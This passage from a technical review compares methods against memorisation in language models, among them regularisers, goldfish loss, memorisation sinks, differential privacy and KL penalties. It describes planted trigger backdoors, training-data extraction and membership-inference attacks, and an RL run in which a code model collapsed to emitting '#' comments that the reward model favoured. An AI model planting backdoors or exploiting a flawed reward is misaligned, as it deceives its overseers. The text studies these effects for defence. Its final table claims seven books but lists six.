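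These scores may overstate how much information the bottleneck removes. The attacker knows the original first layers but not the bottleneck that the company trained after them, so the recorded activations no longer match what the attacker's copy can produce. The matching step could therefore fail even if the activations still contained most of the information. An attacker who obtained some pairs of texts and bottlenecked activations could train a new decoder on them. Kaya and colleagues faced the same ambiguity when noise on the training images defeated an attack without removing the overfitting.

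### What input recovery says about training data

In this attack, the provider recovers prompts and responses from normal use after training, which need not resemble anything in the training set. If the attack fails, the company's prompts may be safer, but the fine-tuned layers could still hold entire records from its training data. A user might then obtain those records by giving the model the right prompt, without seeing any activations.

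In a split system, noise on Z limits what the server's layers can learn about the training inputs from the forward pass, much as it does for layers above a frozen encoder. But fine-tuning also sends gradients back to the server, and these depend on the words the model should have predicted. In a language model, those words come from the same private text. Gu and colleagues attack the system only after training, when no gradients are available, so their results don't show how much information about the text the server's weights gain from the gradients.

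Input recovery can provide evidence about memorisation if the experimenter compares inputs from the training set with similar inputs from outside it. If the training inputs are easier to recover, the weights must hold something specific to them, whereas equal recovery shows only that the representation preserves its inputs. Wang and colleagues made this comparison and mostly found little difference. A bottleneck that made both kinds of input equally hard to recover would protect users' prompts, but experimenters would still need a membership or extraction test to find out whether it had reduced memorisation in the weights.

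## Experiments on language models trained with regularisers

One direct test of a regulariser is to plant known text in the training data, train one language model with the regulariser and one without, and count how much of the planted text each model reproduces. Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) did this in *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models* for models that suggest the next words as someone types. They wrote 50 sentences, called canaries, and mixed them into a collection of Reddit posts. The last two words of each canary would embarrass or harm someone, as in a claim that a politician owed a win to "corporate connections". After training, they gave the model all but the last two words of each canary and checked whether it produced those words under greedy decoding.

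They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time, from scratch, and fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small pretrained transformer. Each canary appeared in 32 to 256 training examples and several times within each example, so the LSTM's training data contained up to about 4,000 copies of a canary. The table shows how many of the 50 canaries the models completed. All the models had 10% dropout unless the table gives a higher rate.

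| Model and regulariser | 32 examples | 64 examples | 128 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, baseline | 10 | 29 | 46 | 50 |
| LSTM, L2 with λ = 0.0000005 | 1 | 26 | 47 | 50 |
| LSTM, L2 with λ = 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 47 |
| LSTM, 30% dropout | 7 | 32 | 48 | 50 |
| DistilGPT2, baseline | 1 | 34 | 50 | 50 |
| DistilGPT2, L2 with λ = 0.0000005 | 0 | 47 | 50 | 50 |
| DistilGPT2, 30% dropout | 1 | 26 | 50 | 50 |

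L2 regularisation adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and works much like weight decay. The smaller λ in the table gave the LSTM its best performance on new text but did little against memorisation. A λ twenty times as large cut the number of completed canaries from 46 to 10 at 128 examples, and lowered next-word accuracy from 26.5% to 25.0%. An attacker who saw the model's four best completions would still have found 19 canaries. At 256 examples, the model completed nearly all the canaries again. The penalty therefore raised the number of repetitions needed for memorisation but did not prevent it, as the theory of weight penalties predicts for repeated content. Extra dropout made little difference and sometimes slightly increased memorisation.

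L2 regularisation did not help DistilGPT2. Downey and colleagues suggest that it failed because the penalty pulls weights towards zero, which may be far from their pretrained values, and they propose penalising the distance from those values instead. A simpler possible explanation is that the penalty was too weak. The largest λ they tried on DistilGPT2 did little for the LSTM, so the experiment does not show whether a strong penalty would work in fine-tuning.

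They also tried a tool that replaces names, dates and numbers in the training data with placeholders. It protected only two of the 50 canaries, but they had written the canaries to evade such filters.

### Three regularisers on very small models

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, tested less common regularisers on TinyMem, a set of small transformers with between 0.4 and 9.6 million parameters. Some of these models learn arithmetic sequences, such as repeated multiplication by 7, and others learn Wikipedia text. On top of L2 regularisation, the researchers added one of three methods:

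- Spectral-norm regularisation penalises large singular values in the weight matrices. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches its input in one direction, so the penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the input.
- Loss truncation drops the examples with the highest loss from each training batch, on the theory that models tend to memorise what they cannot predict. The researchers tried dropping 1%, 5% and 10%.
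- Example-tied dropout gives each training example a few neurons of its own, which are active only when the network trains on that example. Deleting these neurons after training should delete whatever they have stored.

The training data contained two kinds of planted content, noise and backdoors. To add noise, the researchers shifted some of the numbers in 1,000 training sequences by one. In text, these numbers are token IDs, so a shift usually swaps in an unrelated token. In the Wikipedia data, the noisy sequences appeared 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times each. A model has memorised a noisy sequence if, given the first 50 tokens of the clean original, it produces the next 50 with all the planted errors. In a backdoor sequence, a trigger is always followed by one token repeated to the end of the sequence.

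The table gives results for four-layer models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 57 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 57 equally likely tokens. The times listed are in addition to ordinary training time.

| Model and method | Noise: memorised / quality / added time | Backdoor: memorised / quality / added time |
|---|---|---|
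| Language, baseline | 13.1% / perplexity 56.9 / – | 100% / perplexity 63.2 / – |
| Language, spectral norm | 16.5% / 57.6 / 40 min | 16.5% / 57.6 / 3 min |
| Language, loss truncation | 12.9% / 57.3 / 197 min | 13.6% / 56.9 / 84 min |
| Language, example-tied dropout | 0% / infinite / 43 min | 0% / infinite / under 1 min |
| Arithmetic, baseline | 34.7% / accuracy 97.0% / – | 99.5% / accuracy 97.0% / – |
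| Arithmetic, spectral norm | 0.05% / 96.8% / 241 min | 99.8% / 97.8% / 39 min |
| Arithmetic, loss truncation | 12.0% / 95.3% / 26 min | 99.2% / 96.5% / 4 min |
| Arithmetic, example-tied dropout | 0% / 41.6% / 85 min | 0.2% / 36.4% / 19 min |

On language data with noise, loss truncation had almost no effect and spectral-norm regularisation made memorisation slightly worse. Example-tied dropout eliminated memorisation, but the model also failed to learn the language. The only clear success was spectral-norm regularisation on arithmetic data with noise, which almost eliminated memorisation with little loss of accuracy.

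The results for language with a backdoor are contradictory. In the table, two of the regularisers cut memorisation from 100% to about 15% and improved perplexity, yet Sakarvadia and colleagues write that neither substantially prevented memorisation. The two entries are nearly identical to those for noise, with the same perplexity of 57.60 for the spectral norm, so a copying error seems likely. The rule stated for choosing each method's best setting in the arithmetic experiments is also a problem. It takes the highest sum of accuracy and percentage memorised, which would favour settings that memorise more, though this may be a misprint.

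The backdoor is also an odd test of memorisation. For the arithmetic models, the researchers tested it on sequences held out of training, so a high score means that the model learned a general rule about the trigger. There is no particular reason to expect a regulariser that discourages one-off details to remove such a rule.

Sakarvadia and colleagues conclude that regularisers are unlikely to prevent memorisation in production models because they cannot do so reliably in TinyMem. On larger models, Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, they tested only unlearning methods. Larger models tend to memorise more, which supports the conclusion. However, the success of spectral-norm regularisation on arithmetic did not carry over even to language models of the same depth, so there is little reason to expect the failures to carry over to models hundreds of times larger. The language models also trained on the same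 text for up to 100 passes, many more than is usual for large models. These results are a reasonable basis for not relying on the three regularisers tested, but they provide little evidence about regularisers that work differently, such as a KL penalty on the weights.

The speed comparison also unfairly favours unlearning. The best unlearning method removed all the noise from the language model in 93 seconds, but it needs a list of the memorised sequences, which spectral-norm regularisation and loss truncation do not need.

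### Compression during ordinary pretraining

None of the regularisers discussed so far directly limits the information a representation carries about its input. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) provides evidence that large language models reduce this information during ordinary pretraining, without a bottleneck penalty. In a 7B model, information about the output rose first, then information about the input fell, and the representations moved towards the theoretical limit of optimal compression. These are the two phases Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby described in small networks. A 1B model completed the first phase but did not come close to the limit. Most of the information remaining in the representations concerned the last few tokens of the text.

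Larger models memorised more in both the canary and TinyMem experiments, whereas they should memorise less if compression of this kind prevented memorisation. The comparison is rough because those experiments used different and much smaller models, but it fits the earlier point that compression need not remove memorised text, since that text is itself the prediction target. The compression measurements also concern the representations, not the weights.

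### Leaving tokens out of the loss

Dropout changes at random from step to step, so with enough repetitions a network can still learn every token of a passage. The goldfish loss, which Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, introduced, instead leaves out the same tokens every time:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

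G_i is 0 for about one token in k and 1 for the others, and |G| is the number of tokens that count towards the loss. The model still receives the omitted tokens as context but is never trained to predict them. If it later begins to reproduce the passage, it must predict each omitted token from general patterns, and a wrong prediction usually makes the text that follows diverge from the original. Whether a token is omitted depends on the 13 tokens before it, which a hash function converts to a fixed but random-looking number. An article that appears on many websites with different headers therefore has the same tokens omitted each time, except near its start.

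The effect grows with the length of the passage. If a model predicts each memorised token correctly with a probability of 99.9%, it reproduces 256 tokens without an error 77% of the time. If it has never learned a third of the tokens and predicts each of those correctly with a probability of 95%, the figure falls to 1%. For 16 tokens, the same change reduces the figure only from 98% to 75%.

Hans and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B for 100 passes on 100 Wikipedia articles. With the standard loss, the model memorised 84 of them verbatim, despite ordinary weight decay. With the goldfish loss and k = 4, it memorised none. In a more realistic test, they trained a 1.1B model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, with 2,000 Wikipedia passages repeated 50 times each. For k = 3 or 4, the model's continuations overlapped with the originals about as much as those of a model that had never trained on the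 passages. With k = 4, 81% of the first errors occurred at a token omitted from the loss, which supports the explanation of how the method works.

The effect also holds in larger models. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested models with 1B, 3B and 8B parameters on books that they had trained on up to 128 times. It scored their continuations with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and equals 1 for a perfect copy. Most continuations from the standard 8B model scored above 0.95, while the goldfish models stayed below 0.4, although they omitted only 2% of the tokens. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied the goldfish loss to pretrained models with 70B and 405B parameters, omitting half of the tokens, and exact recitation fell to about the level for text outside the additional training data. It rose slightly as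 the 405B model trained, probably because the model had already memorised some of the omitted tokens in its original pretraining on Wikipedia, and the goldfish loss does not remove existing memorisation.

The method is somewhat less efficient than standard training because the omitted tokens contribute nothing to the loss. With k = 4, a model must process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion. Benchmark scores were similar in the 1.1B experiment, and *Positional Fragility in LLMs* also found no loss of performance.

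The privacy protection is incomplete because the model still learns most tokens of every passage, so membership inference remains possible. When Hans and colleagues allowed one false positive per thousand passages outside the training data, a simple attack based on the loss identified over 95% of the training passages with the standard model and under 10% with the goldfish models at k = 3 or 4. But a version that adjusts for how easily each text compresses still identified more than 60% with the goldfish models. The model can also learn short secrets in full. If each digit is one token and k = 4, there is a 5.6% chance that none of the digits in a ten-digit phone number is masked. If some digits are masked, an attacker can try different values for them. A search over 30 candidate continuations at a time failed against k = 3 but recovered more text at larger values of k, and Hans and colleagues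 claim no guarantee of protection.

### Giving repeated text its own neurons

Another approach confines memorisation to a known part of the network and then removes that part. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, began by showing why memorised text is hard to remove after ordinary training. They repeated 100 children's stories 128 times in a training set, then tried to find and delete the neurons that reproduced them. The best existing method worked well on strings of random tokens but not on the stories, because the network used much the same neurons for the stories as for language in general. Results with planted noise, such as TinyMem's, may therefore overstate how easy memorised text usually is to remove.

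Letting repeated text change only a reserved set of neurons also failed. The rest of the network could no longer learn general patterns from that text, and it came to depend on the reserved neurons, so deleting them damaged the model.

Memorisation sinks avoid both problems. In the main small-scale test, they worked as follows:

1. In each layer, 70% of the neurons in the feed-forward part are shared and learn from every sequence. The other 30% form a pool of sinks.
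2. Each sequence has an identifier that switches on the same 30% of the pool every time the sequence appears. The other sinks stay off.
3. After training, the researchers delete all the sinks.

Training on other text between two appearances of a story partly overwrites what the shared neurons have stored about it. The story's own sinks are mostly off during that time, so they keep what they have stored and gradually take over memorising the story. The shared neurons accumulate general patterns because many different sequences reinforce them.

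Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text with some repeated stories. After they deleted the sinks, the gap in loss between repeated and new stories was at most half as large as with standard training. The models did about as well on new stories as standard models, and better than models trained on each story only once. Removing duplicates also reduces memorisation, but would have lost this benefit of repetition.

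Memorisation sinks closely resemble the example-tied dropout that failed on TinyMem, and both build on a 2023 method by Pratyush Maini and colleagues. Ghosal and colleagues also found that deleting the sinks harms larger models less than smaller ones. The small size of the TinyMem models may therefore partly explain the failure, which weakens the argument that methods that fail on TinyMem will also fail on production models.

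Sinks leave up to half of the gap in the shared neurons. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss rather than extraction and have not tested the method against an attacker. Developers also have to recognise repeated text in advance so that all copies get the same identifier. The method tolerated errors in 10% of the identifiers but worked much worse with errors in 50%.

### Differentially private training

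Developers can use differential privacy (DP) without identifying the text that needs protection. At each training step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient for every sequence, shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total. The noise generally obscures a detail from one sequence, but the model can still learn a pattern that thousands of sequences share.

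Downey and colleagues fine-tuned DistilGPT2 in this way with ε = 8. The model completed none of the 50 canaries, even when each appeared in 256 training examples, while a model trained without DP completed all 50. Perplexity on new text rose from 33 to 44. The protection was much stronger than the formal guarantee, which for 256 copies allows an outcome's likelihood to change by a factor of e^2048. Hans and colleagues argue that DP fails when a document appears many times, which is true of the guarantee but not of the protection seen in this experiment.

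DP fine-tuning does not protect text that a model memorised in pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1B-parameter model that Google trained with DP from the start, on the same 13 trillion tokens as Gemma 2 27B. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, so including a sequence can make any outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, ignoring δ. If the sequences were independent, the model could reveal at most about 5.6 bits per sequence under Brown and colleagues' formula, roughly a tenth of the information in a card number.

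However, the guarantee covers a sequence rather than a person or a fact. A long document is split across several sequences, and Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the factor grows from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

To test for memorisation, the VaultGemma team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact matches and no approximate matches with up to 10% of the text changed. Gemma 3 and all the earlier Gemma models had memorised a detectable amount. With no matches in about a million random passages, the true rate for similar text is probably below about three in a million. The test has the usual limits of extraction tests.

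VaultGemma is also a much weaker model than its non-private counterpart, as these benchmark scores show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

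Overall, the model performs about as well as GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Its limited ability alone is unlikely to explain the lack of memorisation, because researchers have extracted training text, including personal information, from GPT-2. Reaching this level took a great deal of computation. The team trained the model for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, or roughly 53 trillion tokens in total.

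Part of the gap to Gemma 3 may be due to the older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than DP. Still, the variation in the loss across tasks fits Feldman's theory of rare examples. VaultGemma loses 3 points on social situations but 28 on trivia, where many of the answers probably appear in few documents. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) finds a smaller gap when the models write freely, measured by FactScore, the percentage of claims in a generated text that a reference source supports. VaultGemma scored 43.2 on AI topics, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 1B, 39.5 compared with 50.4 on science, and 22.0 compared with 26.6 on a set of topics labelled "pretraining".

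## Experiments with KL penalties towards a reference model

The KL penalty in reinforcement learning stops a model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself during training to increase reward. Any effect on memorisation is a by-product, whereas developers use differentially private training specifically to limit memorisation.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the standard objective as

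$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x))\right]$$

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and r is its reward. π_θ is the model being trained, and the reference model π_ref is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. A larger β keeps the two models closer together. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the usual method subtracts the penalty from the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards, adds the penalty to the loss instead.

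In both cases, the algorithm estimates the penalty from responses that the model generates to the training prompts. Changes in the model's responses to other prompts, however large, add nothing to the penalty.

### Resisting new memorisation and preserving old

If the model were flexible enough to reach the exact optimum, that optimum would be

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

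With a KL penalty, the probability of a response depends on its probability under the reference model and on how its reward compares with those of other responses. Suppose the reference model would produce a particular sixteen-digit card number with probability 10⁻¹⁶, and all other responses earn the same reward. For the number to appear half the time, its reward must exceed theirs by 36.8β, where β is the weight of the penalty. This difference is 18.4 at β = 0.5 but 0.18 at β = 0.005, so a strong penalty makes new memorisation much harder.

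By the same formula, the KL penalty preserves memorisation already present in the reference model. If the reference model reproduces a page of a novel 90% of the time and all responses earn the same reward, the optimal policy also reproduces it 90% of the time, whatever the value of β. To reduce this to 10%, other responses must earn 4.4β more reward.

The KL penalty is nevertheless smaller for forgetting the page than for learning the card number. A model that never recites the page, but otherwise matches the reference, has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats on that prompt, compared with 36.8 nats for a model that always produces the card number.

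Staying close to a reference model can also preserve behaviour that developers want. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained several models to respond safely to harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics without a KL penalty. Safety scores fell as the models moved further from their starting points. But at the same KL divergence, models trained with a method designed to resist forgetting kept more of their safety behaviour, so KL divergence alone does not determine how much of it a model loses.

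### Data memorised before reinforcement learning

Pappu and colleagues tested both directions with Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that they trained to complete code. They used a larger model to write 6,554 Python programs about cryptography. The programs rely on an invented library, so the model could not have seen it in pretraining. In 1,489 of them, the researchers replaced a file's location with one of 100 made-up paths containing a person's name, such as `/MyDownloads/TaxReturns/DanielCarter`. The text to recover was the path in these programs and a random line in about 3,500 others.

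To test for memorisation, they gave the model the surrounding code and let it fill the gap by greedy decoding. They applied their counterfactual measure with a normalised edit distance of 0.1, which allows roughly one character in ten to differ. They excluded targets that were very short or resembled something in the prompt. They also searched the whole output for the target, because reinforcement learning tends to make models write more.

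After 18 passes of fine-tuning, the model had memorised 319 of the random lines, or about 9%. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with other prompts and a reward model that had not been trained on the planted programs. At each of three penalty strengths, 43% to 47% of the 319 lines remained memorised. The paper's abstract states that most memorised examples survive, but in these results slightly fewer than half did.

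The penalty made a much larger difference to the file paths:

| Stage | File paths reproduced | Single-line coding score | Multi-line coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 54.8% | 0.507 | 0.260 |
| After, β = 0.5 | 54.8% | 0.519 | 0.263 |
| After, β = 0.1 | 46.8% | 0.431 | 0.262 |
| After, β = 0.005 | 12.6% | 0.217 | 0.206 |

With the strongest penalty, the model reproduced file paths as much as before, while with weaker penalties it reproduced them less. The prompts did not include the planted programs, so the penalty preserved the paths indirectly, by limiting how much the model changed on other code.

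Some of the forgetting at β = 0.005 may reflect a general loss of skill. Reproduction of the paths fell by 77%, but the single-line coding score also fell by 57%. That drop may overstate the damage if the model wrote extra lines after a correct answer, and the multi-line score fell by only 21%. Still, weakening the penalty is not a selective way to remove private data.

The loss of more than half the random lines at β = 0.5 is harder to explain. Perhaps many of the 319 had only just met the threshold, so a small change in the output was enough to disqualify them. The figure also leaves out any lines that the model began to reproduce during reinforcement learning.

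### Data that reaches the model through a reward

Pappu and colleagues next put the planted programs into the reward model's training data and started reinforcement learning from a code model that had not been trained on them. During reinforcement learning, the code model received the programs' prompts but not the missing text. It memorised 0.9% of the random lines and 0% of the file paths, compared with 17.6% and 50% for a model fine-tuned directly on the programs.

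The KL penalty could explain this difference, but so could the small amount of information in a reward. Direct fine-tuning trains the model on every token of the missing text, whereas a reward model only scores what the code model has already generated. If the code model gives a path a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, it would need about 10 billion attempts on average to generate that path once and have it scored.

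To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers reduced β to 0.005. The model collapsed and always produced `#`, which starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40–50% of the lines in the random-line programs, and every target from those programs was labelled positive, so the reward model had probably learned to favour comments. The reported coding scores are hard to reconcile with this account, since a run with an even weaker penalty (β = 0.0005) scored 0.711 on single lines, while one with β = 0.25 scored only 0.394.

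A second attempt avoided the collapse by training the reward model only on the programs with file paths. After 177 passes at β = 0.005, the code model showed no clear memorisation, although its single-line score was still 0.655, down from 0.708 at the start. This is good evidence that the low information content of the reward was enough to prevent memorisation here. It does not rule out an effect of the penalty, because β was never zero.

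Direct preference learning points to the same explanation. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, its loss is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

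The IPO loss also comes from an objective with a KL penalty towards a reference model, but it trains the model on the text of the responses. After IPO, Gemma 2B had memorised 18.2% of the random lines and Gemma 7B 19.5%, about as many as in direct fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the base models differ. Even so, a KL penalty does not prevent memorisation when the training data itself enters the loss.

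The two Gemma models memorised only 0.6% of the file paths, possibly because IPO's target is limited. With β = 0.1, IPO aims to multiply the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one by about 148. That could make a line with a probability of 1% the most likely output, but would leave an invented path with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ very unlikely.

### Prompts and near misses

Pappu and colleagues also tested memorisation of the training prompts, by checking whether the model could continue the first 50 tokens of a prompt with the next 50. A weaker penalty increased this memorisation, the opposite of its effect on the file paths, but the rate stayed below 0.5% after 70 passes at β = 0.005. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled memorisation in a shorter test. The rate stayed below 1% with Gemini Pro, a larger model, and with two other datasets.

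These low rates depend partly on the test. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, which its developers trained on questions with known answers using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model generated 100,000 texts, and some contained training questions word for word. Many training questions were also more likely under the trained model than under the base model, with the probability rising in some cases from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

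A question with a probability of 10⁻⁵ will still appear only about once in 100,000 attempts. It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from familiarity with the style, because there is no comparison with similar questions that the model had not trained on. Barbero and colleagues did not vary the KL penalty, so their result does not show whether a stronger one would have prevented the increase.

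They also compared methods of counting memorised text, using data from the supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2. They found at least ten times as much extracted data when they judged similarity by meaning instead of spelling. One generated arithmetic question nearly matched a training example in its problem, working and answer, but had different wrong options. Its string similarity was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while its similarity in meaning was 0.986. The test that Pappu and colleagues used would also miss such a match. However, similar meaning is weaker evidence of memorisation in mathematics, where many questions follow the same template.

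Membership inference can succeed even when an attacker recovers no text. *Leaky Students* (2026) demonstrates this for on-policy distillation, in which a student model generates responses and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for them. The teacher is given the correct answer for each record, and although the student never trains directly to reproduce that answer, an attack can still detect which records it trained on. A reference distribution that depends on private data can therefore pass information about that data to a model trained to match it.

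### False statements that models generate in training

In reinforcement learning, the model's own responses become training data. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested whether models memorise false statements from these responses. They used GRPO, which rewards the final answer but reinforces the entire response, including the reasoning. A response that correctly names Everest as the highest mountain can therefore be reinforced even if it also says that Everest is in Arizona.

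They trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families separately on two datasets: TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and QuALITY, which contains questions about articles and stories. Each dataset supplied 3,609 training questions, and the models generated eight responses to each question. For each usable question, they extracted one false statement from a correct response and turned it into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as the "correct" option. If h is the statement and p is the last saved version of the model before training reinforced it, the memorisation score is

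$$m(h) = \frac{1}{T-p}\sum_{j=p+1}^{T} a(M_j,h) - a(M_p,h)$$

M_j is the j-th saved version of the model and T is the last. The value of a is 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 otherwise, so the average score is the increase in how often it does so.

The increase averaged 4.83 percentage points across models and datasets, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. On QuALITY, models initially chose the held-out statements about 6 points more often, which left slightly less room for an increase. But on TriviaQA the initial difference was under 2 points, and the result was similar.

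Further tests suggest that the reward causes the effect. False statements from incorrect responses, which receive no reward for their answers, mostly scored near or below zero. In correct responses, statements that the model later retracted scored almost the same as those it did not retract. Memorisation was also stronger on harder questions. In GRPO, a correct response receives about seven times as much positive weight when it is the only correct one of eight as when seven are correct.

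Multiple-choice results do not measure how often a model would produce the false statement on its own, but Atmakuru and Goyal found that the probability of generating the reinforced statements also rose sharply and stayed higher.

The main experiments used no KL penalty. A separate test on QuALITY added one with β = 0.001:

| Model | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.85 | 5.13 |
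| Qwen3-8B | 6.14 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-14B | 5.52 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4.44 | 4.58 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 5.11 | 4.61 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6.88 | 6.15 |

The average fell by 0.52 points, or about 9%, and one model's score rose slightly. This shows that a commonly used penalty does not solve the problem, but it provides little evidence about stronger ones. At β = 0.001, a reward difference of 1 offsets a KL divergence of 1,000 nats. With responses of at most 512 tokens, that is about 2 nats per token, whereas the helpfulness of Sabbaghi and colleagues' fine-tuned models collapsed at around 0.3 nats per token. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards and training stops well before the optimum.

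Even a stronger penalty might have little effect, because the model itself generates the false statements, and they often already have a substantial probability. On QuALITY, the average rate at which models chose the statements rose from 73.5% to 79.2%. If those were the probabilities of an ordinary output, the change would add less than 0.01 nats to the KL divergence, compared with 36.8 nats for the card number.

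This also explains why a reward can cause memorisation here but not in the file-path experiment. The reward is a single number, so it can reinforce a statement that the model has just written but cannot convey a path that the model never generates.

### Why closeness on average does not protect a rare string

This penalty is an average over prompts, much as the penalty in a bottleneck is an average. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 prompts, and its response probabilities match the reference model's exactly on 9,999 of them. On the remaining prompt, it always produces the card number, which the reference model would produce with probability 10⁻¹⁶. The KL divergence on that prompt is 36.8 nats, but the average is only 0.0037 nats. At β = 0.1, an extra reward of 3.7 on that one prompt would outweigh the penalty.

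When Sabbaghi and colleagues model later fine-tuning, they limit the model's average change across prompts, so that it can still change substantially on prompts relevant to its new task. The same flexibility allows it to memorise a rare record.

A separate limit for each prompt would help, but it would have to be strict. With a limit of 1 nat on the card-number prompt, the model could still produce the number about 3% of the time. An attacker who sampled 100 responses would have roughly a 95% chance of seeing it.

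*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) proposes limiting the influence of each training problem instead. GRPO complicates this because it scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt, so changing one reward changes the weight of every response in that group. The scores do not depend on responses to other prompts, however, so the developer can treat the whole group as one record and clip its combined gradient before adding noise. Sampling more responses to each prompt then does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

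## Experiments with bottlenecks added to pretrained language models

All the regularisers tested so far on language models were applied during training. Most people who deploy a language model start from pretrained weights, and few could afford to retrain it. An information bottleneck is one of the few regularisers they could add after training, although if the weights stay unchanged, it can only suppress memorised text, not remove it.

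### Adding noise to a finished model

Fehr and Henderson (2023), in *Nonparametric Variational Regularisation of Pretrained Transformers*, showed that a nonparametric variational information bottleneck (NVIB) can be added to a pretrained model without damaging it. NVIB adds noise to each position's vector and can drop positions. They replaced every attention function in BART, a transformer that summarises text, with NVIB's denoising attention. The converted model wrote exactly the same summaries as the original when there was almost no noise and almost no weight on the extra component that represents unknown content.

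They then increased the noise and the weight of the extra component without any training. To set the scale, they measured how the original model's vectors are distributed, for which about 200 example texts were enough. Over a range of settings, the summaries changed but were about as good as before. The vectors therefore seem to contain a lot of detail that is not needed for summarising.

The added noise also helped with unfamiliar kinds of text. A BART model fine-tuned on XSum, a set of very short news summaries, improved its Rouge-L score (out of 100) from 18.3 to 21.9 on summaries of chat conversations and from 16.6 to 19.4 on longer news summaries. Its score on XSum barely changed (36.4 to 36.3). A second model, fine-tuned on the longer news summaries, gained less than one point on each unfamiliar dataset and lost 0.7 points on the dataset it was fine-tuned on.

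Fehr and Henderson suggest that the noise removed information that the model had overfitted to its training data, but they did not test memorisation. A simpler contributing factor is that the summaries of chats also became shorter and closer in length to the reference summaries.

### A bottleneck before the output layer

El Zein and colleagues tested whether NVIB reduces how much text language models reproduce from books. They froze Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and inserted one new block into each, just before the output layer, which converts each final hidden vector into probabilities for the next token. The block consists of an NVIB layer, denoising attention and a feed-forward part. For comparison, they inserted an ordinary transformer layer in the same place in a second copy of each model.

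The NVIB block has 251 million parameters in Llama and 226 million in Qwen, about 33 million more than the ordinary layer in each model. El Zein and colleagues trained both kinds of layer to predict the next token, making five passes over Mixture-of-Thoughts, a collection of reasoning examples. They also trained the NVIB block with its two KL penalties, each with a weight of 0.001.

The extraction test comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). The test slides a 100-token window along a book, prompts the model with the first part of each window, and computes p_z, the probability that the model continues with exactly the rest. A window counts as extractable if p_z is at least 0.001, or about one success in a thousand attempts. El Zein and colleagues moved the window forward 10 tokens at a time. The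 table shows how many windows were extractable for the seven books they tested on both models.

| Book | Llama: base / ordinary layer / NVIB | Qwen: base / ordinary layer / NVIB |
|---|---|---|
| *Animal Farm* | 1,506 / 502 / 106 | 32 / 18 / 11 |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 1,454 / 556 / 48 | 94 / 64 / 14 |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* | 1,485 / 974 / 351 | 103 / 67 / 42 |
| *Crime and Punishment* | 1,432 / 1,219 / 957 | 600 / 260 / 122 |
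| *The Return of the King* | 142 / 46 / 34 | 90 / 38 / 13 |
| *The Two Towers* | 118 / 31 / 16 | 23 / 8 / 7 |
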